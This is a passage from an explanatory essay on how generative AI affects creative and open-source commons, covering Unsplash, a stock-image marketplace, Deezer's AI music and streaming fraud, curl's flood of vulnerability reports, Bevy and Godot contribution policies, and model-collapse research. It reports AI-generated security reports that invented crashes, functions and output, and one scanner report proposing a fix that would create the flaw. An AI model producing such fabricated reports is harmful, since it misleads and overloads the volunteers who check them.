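Many of the photographers also post on Instagram, where the researchers found no significant change. Their posts there should have fallen too if they had lost interest in photography, or risen if they had moved their work to Instagram. Photographers in the dataset were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that excludes its pictures from AI training. That fits a dislike of unpaid training, but nobody asked the photographers for their reasons, and some may have just wanted the money.

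Few of the 8,298 contributors in the dataset left altogether. About 95.4% kept their accounts, compared with roughly 96.2% of the comparison group, a difference of about 66 people. Nearly all of the lost uploads therefore came from people who kept their accounts but posted less, so a count of members would have missed the effect.

The site deteriorated much less than the uploads did. The researchers estimate that over three years, the release made new pictures about 4% less varied and 2.5% more repetitive. The photographers in the dataset were only some of Unsplash's contributors, and others kept posting. Visitors can also still download the old pictures, so a slowdown in uploads takes a long time to become noticeable.

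### A stock-image marketplace that let AI in

In December 2022 one of the largest stock image marketplaces announced that artists could sell AI-generated images there. Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied what happened next in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, without naming the company. Its customers are businesses, bloggers and journalists, who pay monthly for a set number of images. Every image costs the same, and the artist receives 33% of the price. If a $30 subscription covers ten images, an artist earns about $1 for each one the customer uses.

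The company required artists to label any image they made wholly or partly with AI, and it banned AI for images that show real brands or accompany news. Goldberg and Lam used the ban to form a comparison group. They treated 1,841 search terms, such as "road rage", as separate small markets. They then compared 395 terms for brands such as Starbucks, where AI images remained forbidden, with the other terms, where the company began allowing AI images about six months after the announcement. The data cover 3.3 million images by 62,124 artists.

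*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives revised estimates that match the earlier ones in the direction of every change but differ in size.

| Estimated change after AI images arrived | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images per month | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Active artists working without AI | −22% | −29% |
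| Sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

The 2025 column converts the paper's statistical results into percentages, but its introduction gives smaller figures for new images (78%) and sales (39%), apparently because changes in logarithms were treated as percentages there. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, an article from Stanford's business school, repeats those smaller figures.

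For a search term that would have received 100 new images in a month and sold 24 of them, the usual rate before AI, the 2026 estimates imply 236 new images, 85 made without AI and 151 with it. About 44 of them sell, including 17 made without AI. Customers buy nearly twice as many images, while artists who don't use AI sell seven fewer.

Sales of images made without AI fell by about the same percentage as the number of artists making them, so the average remaining artist sold about as many images as the average artist had before. Those who remained were probably the better sellers to begin with, so their individual sales may still have fallen. Some of the missing artists also haven't left but have switched entirely to AI, which removes them from the monthly count of people uploading images made without it.

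The artists began to withdraw before the AI images arrived. In the six months after the announcement, the number of artists working without AI fell by about 16% relative to the brand markets. They may have expected to lose out to AI images, or they may have been protesting, as the Unsplash photographers seem to have done. Sales fell by about 11% in the same months, perhaps because customers had fewer new images to choose from.

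The brand markets are an imperfect comparison. Before AI, customers bought 82% of new images in the brand markets and 24% in the others. An artist who switched from drawing tennis balls to photographing shopfronts would also count twice, as a loss in one group and a gain in the other, exaggerating the decline. Goldberg and Lam matched the two kinds of market in several other ways and got broadly similar results.

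### Better and more varied images?

Picture quality is hard to measure, so the researchers trained software on sales from before AI arrived to predict which images would sell. Given one image that sold and one that didn't, it gives the sold image the higher score about 72% of the time. New images scored higher after AI arrived, by about 1% in the 2025 paper's tables and by 10% in the 2026 version. Images made without AI improved by 2% in the later version, which suggests that the artists who gave up were the weaker ones. Images score higher if they resemble what customers used to buy, so the software would probably undervalue a picture in a new style.

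Goldberg and Lam changed their view of how AI images affect variety. For the 2025 paper, they converted each image into a list of numbers describing its content and measured how far new images were from the earlier average for the same search term. AI images were further away and more spread out, so they concluded that customers had more variety. The 2026 version finds that AI images are heavily concentrated in a few areas, which may limit their value. A hundred similar pictures of a robot shaking hands, for example, give a customer little more choice than five. The paper also finds that artists working without AI moved into niches.

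Both versions report that customers bought more. Many bought AI images even though they could see the labels and filter those images out. Like a programmer who wants working code, a blogger who wants a picture of an angry driver may not care much whether a person made it.

This case is strong evidence against the claim that a system always gets worse when it loses people. More than a quarter of the artists working without AI disappeared from the monthly counts, yet by the available measures the marketplace served its customers better. The claim holds only where users want something only the departing people can supply. Most of these customers wanted usable pictures, and the marketplace depended on people because only people could make them until 2022.

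Some customers may still have been worse off. The 2025 paper found that images made without AI improved on average, but the ones customers bought did not. Goldberg and Lam suggest that the large number of AI images made good ones by people harder to find. In the smallest markets, production shifted almost entirely to AI, so a customer who insisted on a human photograph of an obscure subject might find nothing new. The study counts an image as sold if anyone has ever bought it, which shows that customers bought more kinds of image but doesn't measure how satisfied they were.

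Legal requirements helped human artists a little. An image showing a recognisable person needs that person's signed release, which is awkward to obtain for an AI-generated face. In markets consisting mainly of pictures of people, the number of artists working without AI fell by about 20%, compared with 24% elsewhere.

Artists who post for attention rather than sales have also cut back. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studied Pixiv, a large site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation, after the launch of a popular image generator. Most established artists did not adopt AI as a main tool, and among these, illustrators uploaded significantly less. Comic artists, whose characters must look the same from one panel to the next, were less affected. Comic artists presumably dislike AI training as much as illustrators do, so the difference suggests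 that competition caused the decline. Illustrators who drew characters that AI users favoured, such as those from Pokémon, reduced their uploads most. Those more exposed to AI also drew a wider range of characters and avoided the tags common on AI posts.

Marketplaces can also limit how much anyone uploads. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports that in spring 2025 Adobe's library held about 313 million AI images and 342 million conventional ones, after about three years of AI uploads and twenty years of conventional uploads. Adobe has reportedly restricted submissions in response. A cap of, say, 200 images a week would stop someone from uploading thousands of generated images but wouldn't affect a photographer who submits thirty.

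### Deezer: half the uploads, a sliver of the listening

Deezer, a French music streaming service, has published the most detailed figures on AI music. Since January 2025, it has used software to detect tracks generated entirely by AI. The first three columns below come from its announcements, including Deezer (2025) and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), and from ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms*. The last column is the number of other tracks, calculated from those figures.

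| Date | AI tracks per day | Share of uploads | Other tracks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | about 91,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 97,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |
| June 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | about 90,000 on peak days |

AI uploads more than quadrupled in 14 months, while the number of other tracks hardly changed. I see no sign in these figures that musicians are giving up the way the stock artists did. But these are counts of tracks, not musicians, and the last column includes songs that musicians made partly with AI and any AI tracks that the software missed.

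Listeners play very little of this music. AI tracks account for 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of streams across the whole catalogue. If the full 85% were fraudulent, genuine listening to AI tracks would make up 0.15–0.45% of all streams. Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, told Michigan Public (2025) that the company had wondered whether the uploads reflected a new musical scene or a change in young people's taste. It found that much of the material was essentially spam.

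The uploaders profit because of how streaming services pay. A typical service puts part of its subscription income into a pool and divides the pool among musicians according to their plays. Suppose 1,000 subscribers pay $10 a month and the service puts $7 of each payment into the pool, for a total of $7,000. If they play songs 700,000 times that month, each play earns its musician one cent.

Now a fraudster opens ten accounts for a total of $100 and has software play AI tracks on them around the clock, about 10,000 plays per account. The pool grows to $7,070, but the service divides it among 800,000 plays, so each play earns 0.88 cents. The fraudster collects $884. The real musicians receive $6,186 instead of $7,000, although their audience listened as much as before.

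Fraudsters can inflate the plays of any recording, and most still seem to do it without AI. If AI tracks receive 1–3% of streams on Deezer, they would account for roughly a tenth to a third of its fraudulent plays. AI makes the fraud harder to notice because fraudsters can spread plays across many songs, which used to be expensive to record. A single unknown track with 100,000 plays looks suspicious, but a thousand tracks with 100 plays each look like the work of a thousand obscure bands.

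Deezer removes the plays it identifies as fraudulent from the pool before paying anyone. If it catches 90% of the fraudster's plays in the example, the remaining 10,000 earn about $99.60, slightly less than the accounts cost. So a service can make the scheme unprofitable without catching every fake play. Deezer concludes that the effect on its musicians' royalties is minimal. That conclusion depends on how much fraud Deezer has failed to detect, which nobody can count, and it does not cover services that check less carefully.

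Human musicians also lose income through ordinary competition when real listeners choose AI music. If subscribers chose AI songs for 2% of their plays, human musicians would lose 2% of the royalty pool. A study for CISAC, the international body for authors' and composers' royalty societies, estimates that nearly 25% of creators' revenues could be at risk by 2028. Deezer took part in that study, but the share of listening that goes to AI music on its own platform is still far below that level.

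### Labels, filters and recommendations

Deezer has labelled AI music for listeners since June 2025 and keeps AI tracks out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. In July 2026 it said it would also delete AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody had played for six months. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) announced a switch, due before the end of the year, that lets users remove AI music from their search results. By the time of the announcement, Deezer had kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations.

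These measures depend on the detector, which looks for faint traces that music generators leave in the sound. Deezer reports that the detector misses about two AI tracks in every 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. At 90,000 uploads of each kind a day, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human ones. Deezer labels whole albums to reduce mistakes further. But according to Michigan Public, Deezer's researchers acknowledged in 2025 that the tool detected songs only from certain generators and that people could get round it. Deezer has since made it better at recognising unfamiliar generators, though uploaders still have reason to look for ways past it.

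Other platforms ask creators to declare their use of AI. Fortune's *Spotify asks creators to label songs when they're AI generated* (2026) reports that Spotify lets artists list where they used AI in a song and plans to help determine whether an artist's profile represents a real person. The previous year, a fake band called the Velvet Sundown attracted many listeners, with AI-generated photographs of its imaginary members.

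Declarations of AI use work when the penalty for lying outweighs the gain. On the stock-image marketplace, an artist caught hiding AI use loses the account and every image in it. Lying also gains the artist little, because all images sell at the same price. By contrast, none of the AI-assisted novels in the Amazon study disclosed the use of AI. A royalty fraudster with disposable accounts also has little reason to be honest. Even accurate labels wouldn't stop the fraud, because software that plays songs to collect royalties can play them regardless of who made them and doesn't need recommendations to find them.

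Labels and exclusion can affect only real listeners, who need help telling AI songs from human ones. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries that Ipsos ran for Deezer in October 2025, 97% failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human one. If they had to judge each song as AI or human, random guessing would have got all three right one time in eight, so the listeners did worse than chance. They probably took the AI songs for human ones. In the same survey, 80% wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music, and 45% of streaming users said they would filter it out. Yet Deezer (2026) reports that 43% of people who switch to its service already have AI tracks in their playlists, perhaps without knowing it.

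AI tracks make up half of uploads to Deezer but only 1–3% of streams, which the company credits to its exclusion policy. However, most new songs by unknown musicians also get few plays, and Deezer has not published a comparison with them. AI tracks' share of streams has also grown since the labels appeared. Arab News' *Deezer launches free AI music detector for users of major streaming platforms* cites a 2025 company report that put the share at about 0.5%, with up to 70% of those plays fraudulent. If 70% were fraudulent, real listening was about 0.15% of streams, which is at the bottom of the current range for real listening, so much of the growth may be fraud.

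Deezer could measure the policy's effect directly by letting AI tracks back into recommendations for a small random group of users and comparing what they play with what other users play. The new switch will also show how many of the people who say they would avoid AI music actually turn it off.

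## Open-source software: AI contributions and the volunteers who check them

Anyone may read, copy and change the code of open-source software. Like buyers of stock images, its users want something that works and seldom ask who made it. Anyone may also report a flaw or propose a change to a project's code, called a pull request. But the project still needs a few trusted people, called maintainers, to read each submission and decide what to do about it.

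One such project is curl, a tool for moving data across the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the project handled security reports at the time, when three or four arrived each week. One of seven maintainers usually replied within the hour, and several of them might then spend hours or days working out whether the fault existed and whether it was a vulnerability, meaning a fault that an attacker could exploit, or an ordinary bug. Most reports described no security problem.

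### Hours per useful report

Suppose checking a report takes one hour, and a project gets 20 reports a week, four of them valid. Maintainers spend 20 hours a week checking them, or five hours for each valid report. If AI adds 60 worthless reports a week, maintainers need 80 hours to find the same four, or 20 hours for each. Wikipedia's volunteers face the same kind of congestion when they check AI-generated references.

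Sending a report takes much less time than checking one. For example, if a project pays $1,000 for a real vulnerability and a careless AI report has a 2% chance of describing one, the sender earns an average of $20 for ten minutes with a chatbot. If each report takes an hour to check, the maintainers spend an average of 50 hours for every flaw they pay for.

### curl stops paying for reports

In April 2019, curl began paying for vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programs. The flow of junk reports became intense during 2025. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg's slides for a talk, examines a report that attributed a crash that never happened to a function that did not exist, and included made-up output as proof.

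According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, Stenberg first added a form on which reporters had to say whether AI had helped them. The first three or four answered honestly, but later ones did not disclose their AI use. Bans failed because banned reporters could open new accounts the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the rewards would stop on 31 January 2026.

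The project also left HackerOne, but it returned in March because GitHub, which hosts its code, was not good enough for handling reports. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), junk reports were no longer a problem from then on. In October, Stenberg confirmed in *ignore the slop* (2026) that worthless reports had practically disappeared since the spring.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from ending the rewards. People guessing for money no longer had a reason to send reports, but AI models were also getting better at finding real flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites a benchmark on which language models found under 20% of vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Reports to curl also increased without payment. A comparison with similar projects that kept their rewards through the spring would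 help separate the two causes.

### Accurate reports, ten a day

The new reports were mostly accurate, and by April 2026 curl was receiving them at a little over twice the 2025 rate. During one bad week in October, about ten arrived each day, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October 2026.

According to a summary of *High-Quality Chaos*, the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15–16%, so maintainers checked six or seven reports for each vulnerability they found. The work per vulnerability was back to normal, but the total was higher because there were more reports. If each report takes an hour to check, 3.5 reports a week take 3.5 hours and 70 take 70 hours.

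An hour per report is also too low an estimate. Stenberg says each one takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a claim about a function that doesn't exist, but when a report correctly describes odd behaviour, the maintainer must judge whether that behaviour could ever hurt anyone. AI models often find strange combinations of settings that no real program is likely to use, and several people running the same tools report the same discovery.

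Ignoring such reports, as people who dislike AI have advised Stenberg to do, would leave curl's users exposed to real flaws. Some maintainers also sell support that includes secure releases. The project also can't keep minor vulnerabilities off the CVE list, the public catalogue of known flaws. If it leaves a real one out, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will add it (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*).

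Since 26 October, curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, where outsiders can help to assess and fix them. Over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. The change spreads the work among more people but does not reduce it, and it gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws.

The next large batch came from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and offers open-source projects a free scanning service. The curl project signed up, and on 5 November it received 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

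| Verdict on Anthropic's report | Number |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

At an hour per report, checking the batch took nine hours per vulnerability, but only a little over one hour per genuine fault. The low valid share therefore doesn't mean the reports were worthless. But users had typically never run into these faults, and fixing them still took work. Eleven remained open two weeks later. The one completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it described, so maintainers could not safely have accepted the suggested fixes without reading them. Stenberg is considering leaving the service if the findings stay this trivial.

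Users of curl have gained from the flood. The October release fixed 24 published vulnerabilities and came out after six weeks instead of the usual eight. The maintainers are worse off, and Stenberg describes all the key ones as strained and overloaded. There is less evidence that people are leaving. In his weekly letter of 16 October 2026, Stenberg mentions that one member had left curl's security team and that the maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl supports, will stop work in April 2027, but he gives no reason for either.

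### What Anthropic's ledger counts

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its models to find software flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and lists some of the results in a public ledger. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, reviewed the ledger in November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's count of the 7,349 entries.

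| Status on 2 November 2026 | Entries |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. That makes them look slower than they are, because many of the 4,866 flaws were less than two months old. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) shows that the ledger listed only 2,096 flaws as reported but not fixed in early September.

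Anthropic's own dashboard also gives a higher number of fixes: 629 flaws for which a project has published a fix, whether or not the maintainers replied to the report (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). It showed 421 in early September, so by this count fixes rose by 208 in two months, compared with 15 in the ledger. The larger figure is probably closer to the truth, because Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in bulk. Even so, the number of reported flaws still waiting in the ledger grew about thirteen times as fast as the number of fixes.

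Anthropic has the same shortage of checkers. By October, human reviewers, including outside security firms, had checked only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 possible flaws its models had found. Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked to receive everything. At one hour each, checking those reports would take maintainers about two and a half working years.

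Checking reports before sending them seems to help. KIberblick runs a much smaller scanning service, which verifies each flaw and attaches a demonstration before it contacts a project. It reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and 80% of the flaws now have fixes. The comparison with Anthropic is rough because KIberblick is describing its own product and chose the projects itself.

### Bevy's ban and Godot's

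A project can refuse AI-written code more easily than it can refuse an accurate report of a flaw. The maintainers of Bevy, a free game engine, voted to ban all AI-generated contributions, and Bevy's *AI Policy* explains why they dropped the ban.

Reviewers could rarely prove that code came from AI. An accusation could lead to the rejection of good work, and perhaps to its author's exclusion from the community. Reviewers had to choose between acting on a suspicion and accepting a denial that nobody could check. The policy's history section concludes that the ban punished disclosure instead of use and saved maintainers no time. In August, project lead Anderson (2026) wrote in *Bevy's Sixth Birthday*, a review of the year, that the ban had encouraged "toxic witch hunts" and lying to maintainers, and that everyone was tired.

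Bevy's replacement policy allows careful use of AI for some code. Contributors must disclose it and understand every line well enough to explain the design. The policy still forbids AI-made images and sound, as well as AI-written documentation and messages. Maintainers can test a contributor's understanding by asking a question, which is easier than proving where code came from. But nobody has to review AI-assisted work, so contributors who disclose AI use may wait longer for a reviewer, which leaves some of the old incentive to hide it.

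The quarrel did not visibly stop newcomers from contributing. According to Anderson's totals, 236 people contributed for the first time in the year to August 2026, compared with an average of 258 a year over Bevy's first five years. Pull requests rose to 3,487, about a third above the earlier average, and maintainers merged a similar share to before. The number of newcomers could still have fallen recently, because the project may have attracted more than 258 a year towards the end of those five years.

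Godot, another free game engine, moved toward banning AI-authored code. PC Gamer's *Open source game engine Godot will no longer accept AI-authored code contributions* (2026) reports that its maintainers had called the stream of poor AI submissions "increasingly draining and demoralizing". Godot (2026) said that reviewing pull requests was its largest bottleneck, and gave the supply of maintainers as a reason for the change. A new programmer whose mistakes are explained by a reviewer may learn enough to review other people's work in a few years, but someone who merely pastes the explanation into a chatbot does not get that training.

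The amount of AI code Godot accepted before the ban is uncertain. Outlook Respawn (2026) reports that 47 of about 3,700 changes (1.3%) merged over two release cycles came with an AI disclosure. Rémi Verschelde, one of the project's leaders, said maintainers trust disclosed AI work less and examine it more closely. This gave contributors a reason not to disclose, so the true share was probably higher.

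### Closed doors, vouching and limits on entries

Some projects no longer accept changes from outsiders, or accept them only from people an existing contributor has vouched for. These rules save the most checking time because nobody has to read a stranger's code. They also turn away the newcomers Godot hopes to train. Under a vouching rule, each of Bevy's 236 first-time contributors would have needed to find someone to vouch for them before the project had seen any of their work. Neither rule helps with security flaws, which exist no matter who reports them.

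Limiting open pull requests is a milder measure. After a steep rise in AI-aided pull requests, curl cut the number that any contributor may have open at once to two. The limit applies whether or not the contributor uses AI, so reviewers don't have to guess who wrote the code, and it doesn't affect a newcomer with one good change. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, suspects that some contributors do not understand the changes their AI agents have produced, and the limit gives maintainers time to ask about each one.

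Computer scientists have turned to similar limits for research papers. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited each author to five submissions for the 2027 edition because AI had made it much easier to write papers without understanding them. The conference still received 1,665 submissions, about double the usual number. This suggests that the growth came largely from more people submitting, which a limit per person cannot stop.

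### Users who no longer visit

AI can also harm an open-source project by reducing contact between its users and maintainers. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models this effect. In vibe coding, a person describes a program and an AI agent writes it, choosing and combining open-source packages. The person may never learn which packages the agent used. Yet many maintainers rely on direct contact with users to build a reputation, find consulting work or sell paid extras.

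In the model, a developer builds a package, finds out how good it is, and then decides whether to share it. Sharing has a fixed cost for documentation and upkeep. Suppose a package has 10,000 users, each direct user is worth $1 a year to the developer, and sharing costs $6,000 a year. If everyone uses the package directly, the developer gains $4,000 a year. If half of them start using it through AI, the developer earns only $5,000, a net loss of $1,000. A developer who cares only about the return then stops sharing, even though the package still has 10,000 users.

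AI also makes packages easier to build and use, which has the opposite effect. In the model, a user's benefit is the average quality of packages, multiplied by their ease of use and by the number of packages raised to the power 1/σ, where σ measures how interchangeable packages are. If σ is 3, losing half the packages multiplies the benefit by 0.5^(1/3), or about 0.79. To compensate, AI would have to make the remaining packages about 26% easier to use.

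Koren and colleagues conclude that if maintainers earn only from direct users, widespread vibe coding eventually leaves software users worse off. The result depends on people switching to AI readily as it improves. If only professional programmers used AI and everyone else still used packages directly, the model predicts more shared software of higher quality.

The main example is Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for styling web pages. Downloads kept rising, but its creator reported in 2026 that visits to the documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. This supports the assumption that use of a project can grow while users' contact with it falls. Tailwind is only one project, though, and its downloads overstate how many people use it because automated systems also download packages.

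Bevy's totals partly fit the same pattern. Its downloads rose by 3.9 million in the year to August 2026, more than in the previous five years combined. Its chat server, which had reached 22,000 members in five years, gained only about 1,400. But messages there increased faster than before, first-time contributions held up, and the project published three major releases.

The curl case challenges the model's assumption that contact with users rewards maintainers. Koren and colleagues count bug reports as one of the forms of attention that keep projects going, but AI has brought curl far more reports, and its maintainers are struggling to keep up. Some of these maintainers also earn money from support contracts, which need not depend on how many people read the documentation. The model assumes that each package has a single decision-maker, so it leaves out the strain on a team that shares the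 checking.

Bevy and curl are well-known projects that survived, so they are weak evidence about small ones whose only maintainer may have given up. Counting new projects would not settle the matter, because only about 10 million of GitHub's 125 million code repositories have ever received a star, the site's mark of approval. Researchers could instead study packages that other software relied on before AI agents became common, and compare those that earned money from visitors to their documentation with those that were funded by support contracts or donations. If releases and first-time contributors fell only in the first group, that would be good evidence for the model.

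## Training data: AI models that learn from AI output and a shrinking human record

AI companies train language models on text collected from the web, including Wikipedia articles, Stack Overflow answers and Reddit threads. AI can damage this material for later models through two feedback loops, which people often confuse. In the first, AI-generated text enters the training data, so new models learn from the output of old ones. In the second, people publish less because an AI tool has already solved their problem, so some new knowledge never reaches a public archive.

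A company can limit how much its models learn from AI output by keeping its old data and filtering the new, but neither step helps with the shrinking supply of human writing. Text saved in 2022 contains almost no chatbot output, but it also has no information about a programming library released in 2026.

### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety in AI models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. A bell curve is the simplest example, because its mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean) describe it completely. Suppose the heights of adults in a town have a mean of 170 cm and a variance of 100, so the standard deviation is 10 cm. A first "model" stores only the mean and variance of 100 residents' heights, then generates 100 imaginary heights from its curve. A second model fits a new curve to those heights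 and generates another 100, and so on, with no further measurements of real people.

The first of two problems is that the mean drifts. The average of 100 heights typically misses the true mean by about 1 cm. The next model starts from that wrong mean and adds its own error, and nothing corrects the accumulated error.

Second, the spread shrinks. Any 100 heights lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so a model that adds up the squared distances and divides by 100 gets a variance 1% too small on average. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original, and the standard deviation is about 6 cm. Even if the mean had stayed at 170 cm, the share of people over two metres would have fallen from about one in 740 to one in three million.

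Statisticians correct for the 1% loss by dividing by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance constant. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), the paper that made the problem famous, proved that the variance eventually goes to zero even with this correction. The average stays constant only because the variance grows by chance in a few runs, while it shrinks in most.

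Text loses rare items in a similar way. If a word makes up 1% of a text, a random sample of 100 words misses it 37% of the time. A model that learns only from that sample can never produce the word.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a real language model, Meta's small OPT-125m. They trained it further on a standard collection of text, had it continue every passage, and used the continuations to train the next generation. They scored each generation by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Training on the real text reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Generations trained only on generated text scored 20 to 28 points worse. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original text into every round, the models got only slightly worse, but they had also trained those models for longer, which may explain part of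 the difference.

### Keeping the old data beside the new

In most early experiments each round of AI output replaced the data before it. But the web doesn't lose its old pages when a company releases a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two situations by training series of small language models on simple children's stories. When each round's output replaced the previous data, the error rose round after round. When it joined the previous data, the error stayed level or fell. (The "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the starting data, whoever wrote it.)

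They also worked out why in a simplified model that fits straight-line relationships. If the first model's squared error is 1 and new data replace old, every round adds another 1. If new data join the old, the data from round 10 are only a tenth of the total, so their noise shifts the estimate by a tenth as much and adds a hundredth to the squared error. The total error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds about 1.64. If the old data are thrown away but each round generates more than the last, the error grows slowly without limit.

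| Rounds | New data replace old | Replaced by ever larger AI datasets | New data join old | Same amount of data, all real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

The last column shows what the bound leaves out. After 100 rounds, the model that kept all the data has 100 times as much as the first model but is still somewhat worse, so the AI data did little harm but didn't help. If the added data had been real, the model's error would have fallen to a hundredth of the first model's.

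Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that keeps growing, so by their definition the fourth column shows no collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data, and by that definition the same column shows severe collapse. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reviewed 28 publications on the subject and found eight definitions, some of which conflict.

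Models can also lose variety while their error stays bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of celebrities' faces, and in that experiment the error kept rising slowly even when they kept all the old data. The generated faces still differed in major ways such as gender, but rarer features such as glasses and accessories disappeared.

### Two results about one per cent

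Two findings about synthetic data, meaning data that a model generated, seem to contradict each other. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), collapse is inevitable when synthetic data replaces all real data, but not when even 1% of the data is real. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues found that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving performance.

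The first result is about whether models get worse without limit over many generations, while the second is about whether one model, trained once on a mixture, keeps getting better as the mixture grows.

A house-price model illustrates the second result. Suppose an extra room actually adds $10,000 to a price, but adds $12,000 in the AI-generated records. A model trained on a huge dataset with 1% AI records will estimate about $10,020. Doubling the dataset doesn't remove the $20 error, because 1% of the new records are AI-generated too. With 10% AI records the estimate is $10,200, and with half it is $11,000. The error keeps shrinking toward zero as the dataset grows only if all the records are real.

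In this example, performance at 1% stops improving at an error of $20, and most models would never get that close. The floor also depends on how wrong the AI records are. If a better generator put the room at $10,200, the error at 1% would be $2. "Strong" collapse therefore limits performance, but the effect can be small. Dohmatob and colleagues found that poor synthetic data generally harm bigger models more, although their theory predicts the reverse above a certain size. Experiments with GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, supported the theory.

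More recent work has not settled how much real data is enough. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies the type of model behind many image generators and finds that errors built up from one generation to the next when only 10% of each round's data were fresh. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites some researchers who think that accumulating data only delays collapse and others who have proved that it keeps models stable under certain conditions.

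### How laboratories train, and what happened

Schaeffer and colleagues ask which of these experiments resemble the work of the leading laboratories. The laboratories keep their old data and add to it. Meta, for example, trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), its second on 2 trillion and its third on 15 trillion. The laboratories also filter the data they collect and train each new model from scratch instead of continuing from the last one. The most alarming results depend on training each model only on its predecessor's output, which no leading laboratory does.

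In the simplest theoretical setting, the number of generations before a model collapses to producing only one thing is proportional to the size and variety of the dataset. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that the public stock of text is around a quadrillion tokens, and calculate that people could train trillions of models before noticing this kind of collapse.

However, they assume that the human share of available text is falling, and they don't know whether it will approach zero. They forecast that models will maintain their average performance but lose some rare material, which could hurt minority groups in particular. The paper dates from March 2025 and covers only the first, large-scale stage of training.

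Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, are more worried. They write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that researchers generally consider it irreversible. That is fair for a chain of models whose makers have lost the original data, but a laboratory with a saved copy can go back to it. The remedies they review include watermarks, hidden signals in AI output that would let a company filter it out, but only if other companies' models add them too.

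The evidence so far counts against the strongest predictions. AI text has been spreading online since late 2022, and models kept improving through 2026. For example, they became much better at finding software flaws, which is why curl received so many accurate reports.

Better algorithms and training on tasks with checkable answers each account for part of the improvement. In that kind of training, a model might attempt a programming problem hundreds of times while a separate program tests each attempt, and the training then favours the attempts that passed. The model is learning from its own output, as in the bell-curve example, but the tests add outside information, as if someone had checked each imaginary height against a real resident and thrown out the ones that didn't fit.

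AI text may still be harmful. Models might have improved faster with cleaner data, and popular benchmarks mostly measure common skills, while the theory predicts that models lose rare knowledge first.

### An archive that people and AI both write

The second loop involves people's behaviour, so it is harder to model. Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, put both loops into one set of equations. They follow five quantities over time: the size of a shared archive, its quality, the skill of AI models trained on it, the skill of the people who use it, and the number of questions people put to AI. The equation for size is the easiest to read:

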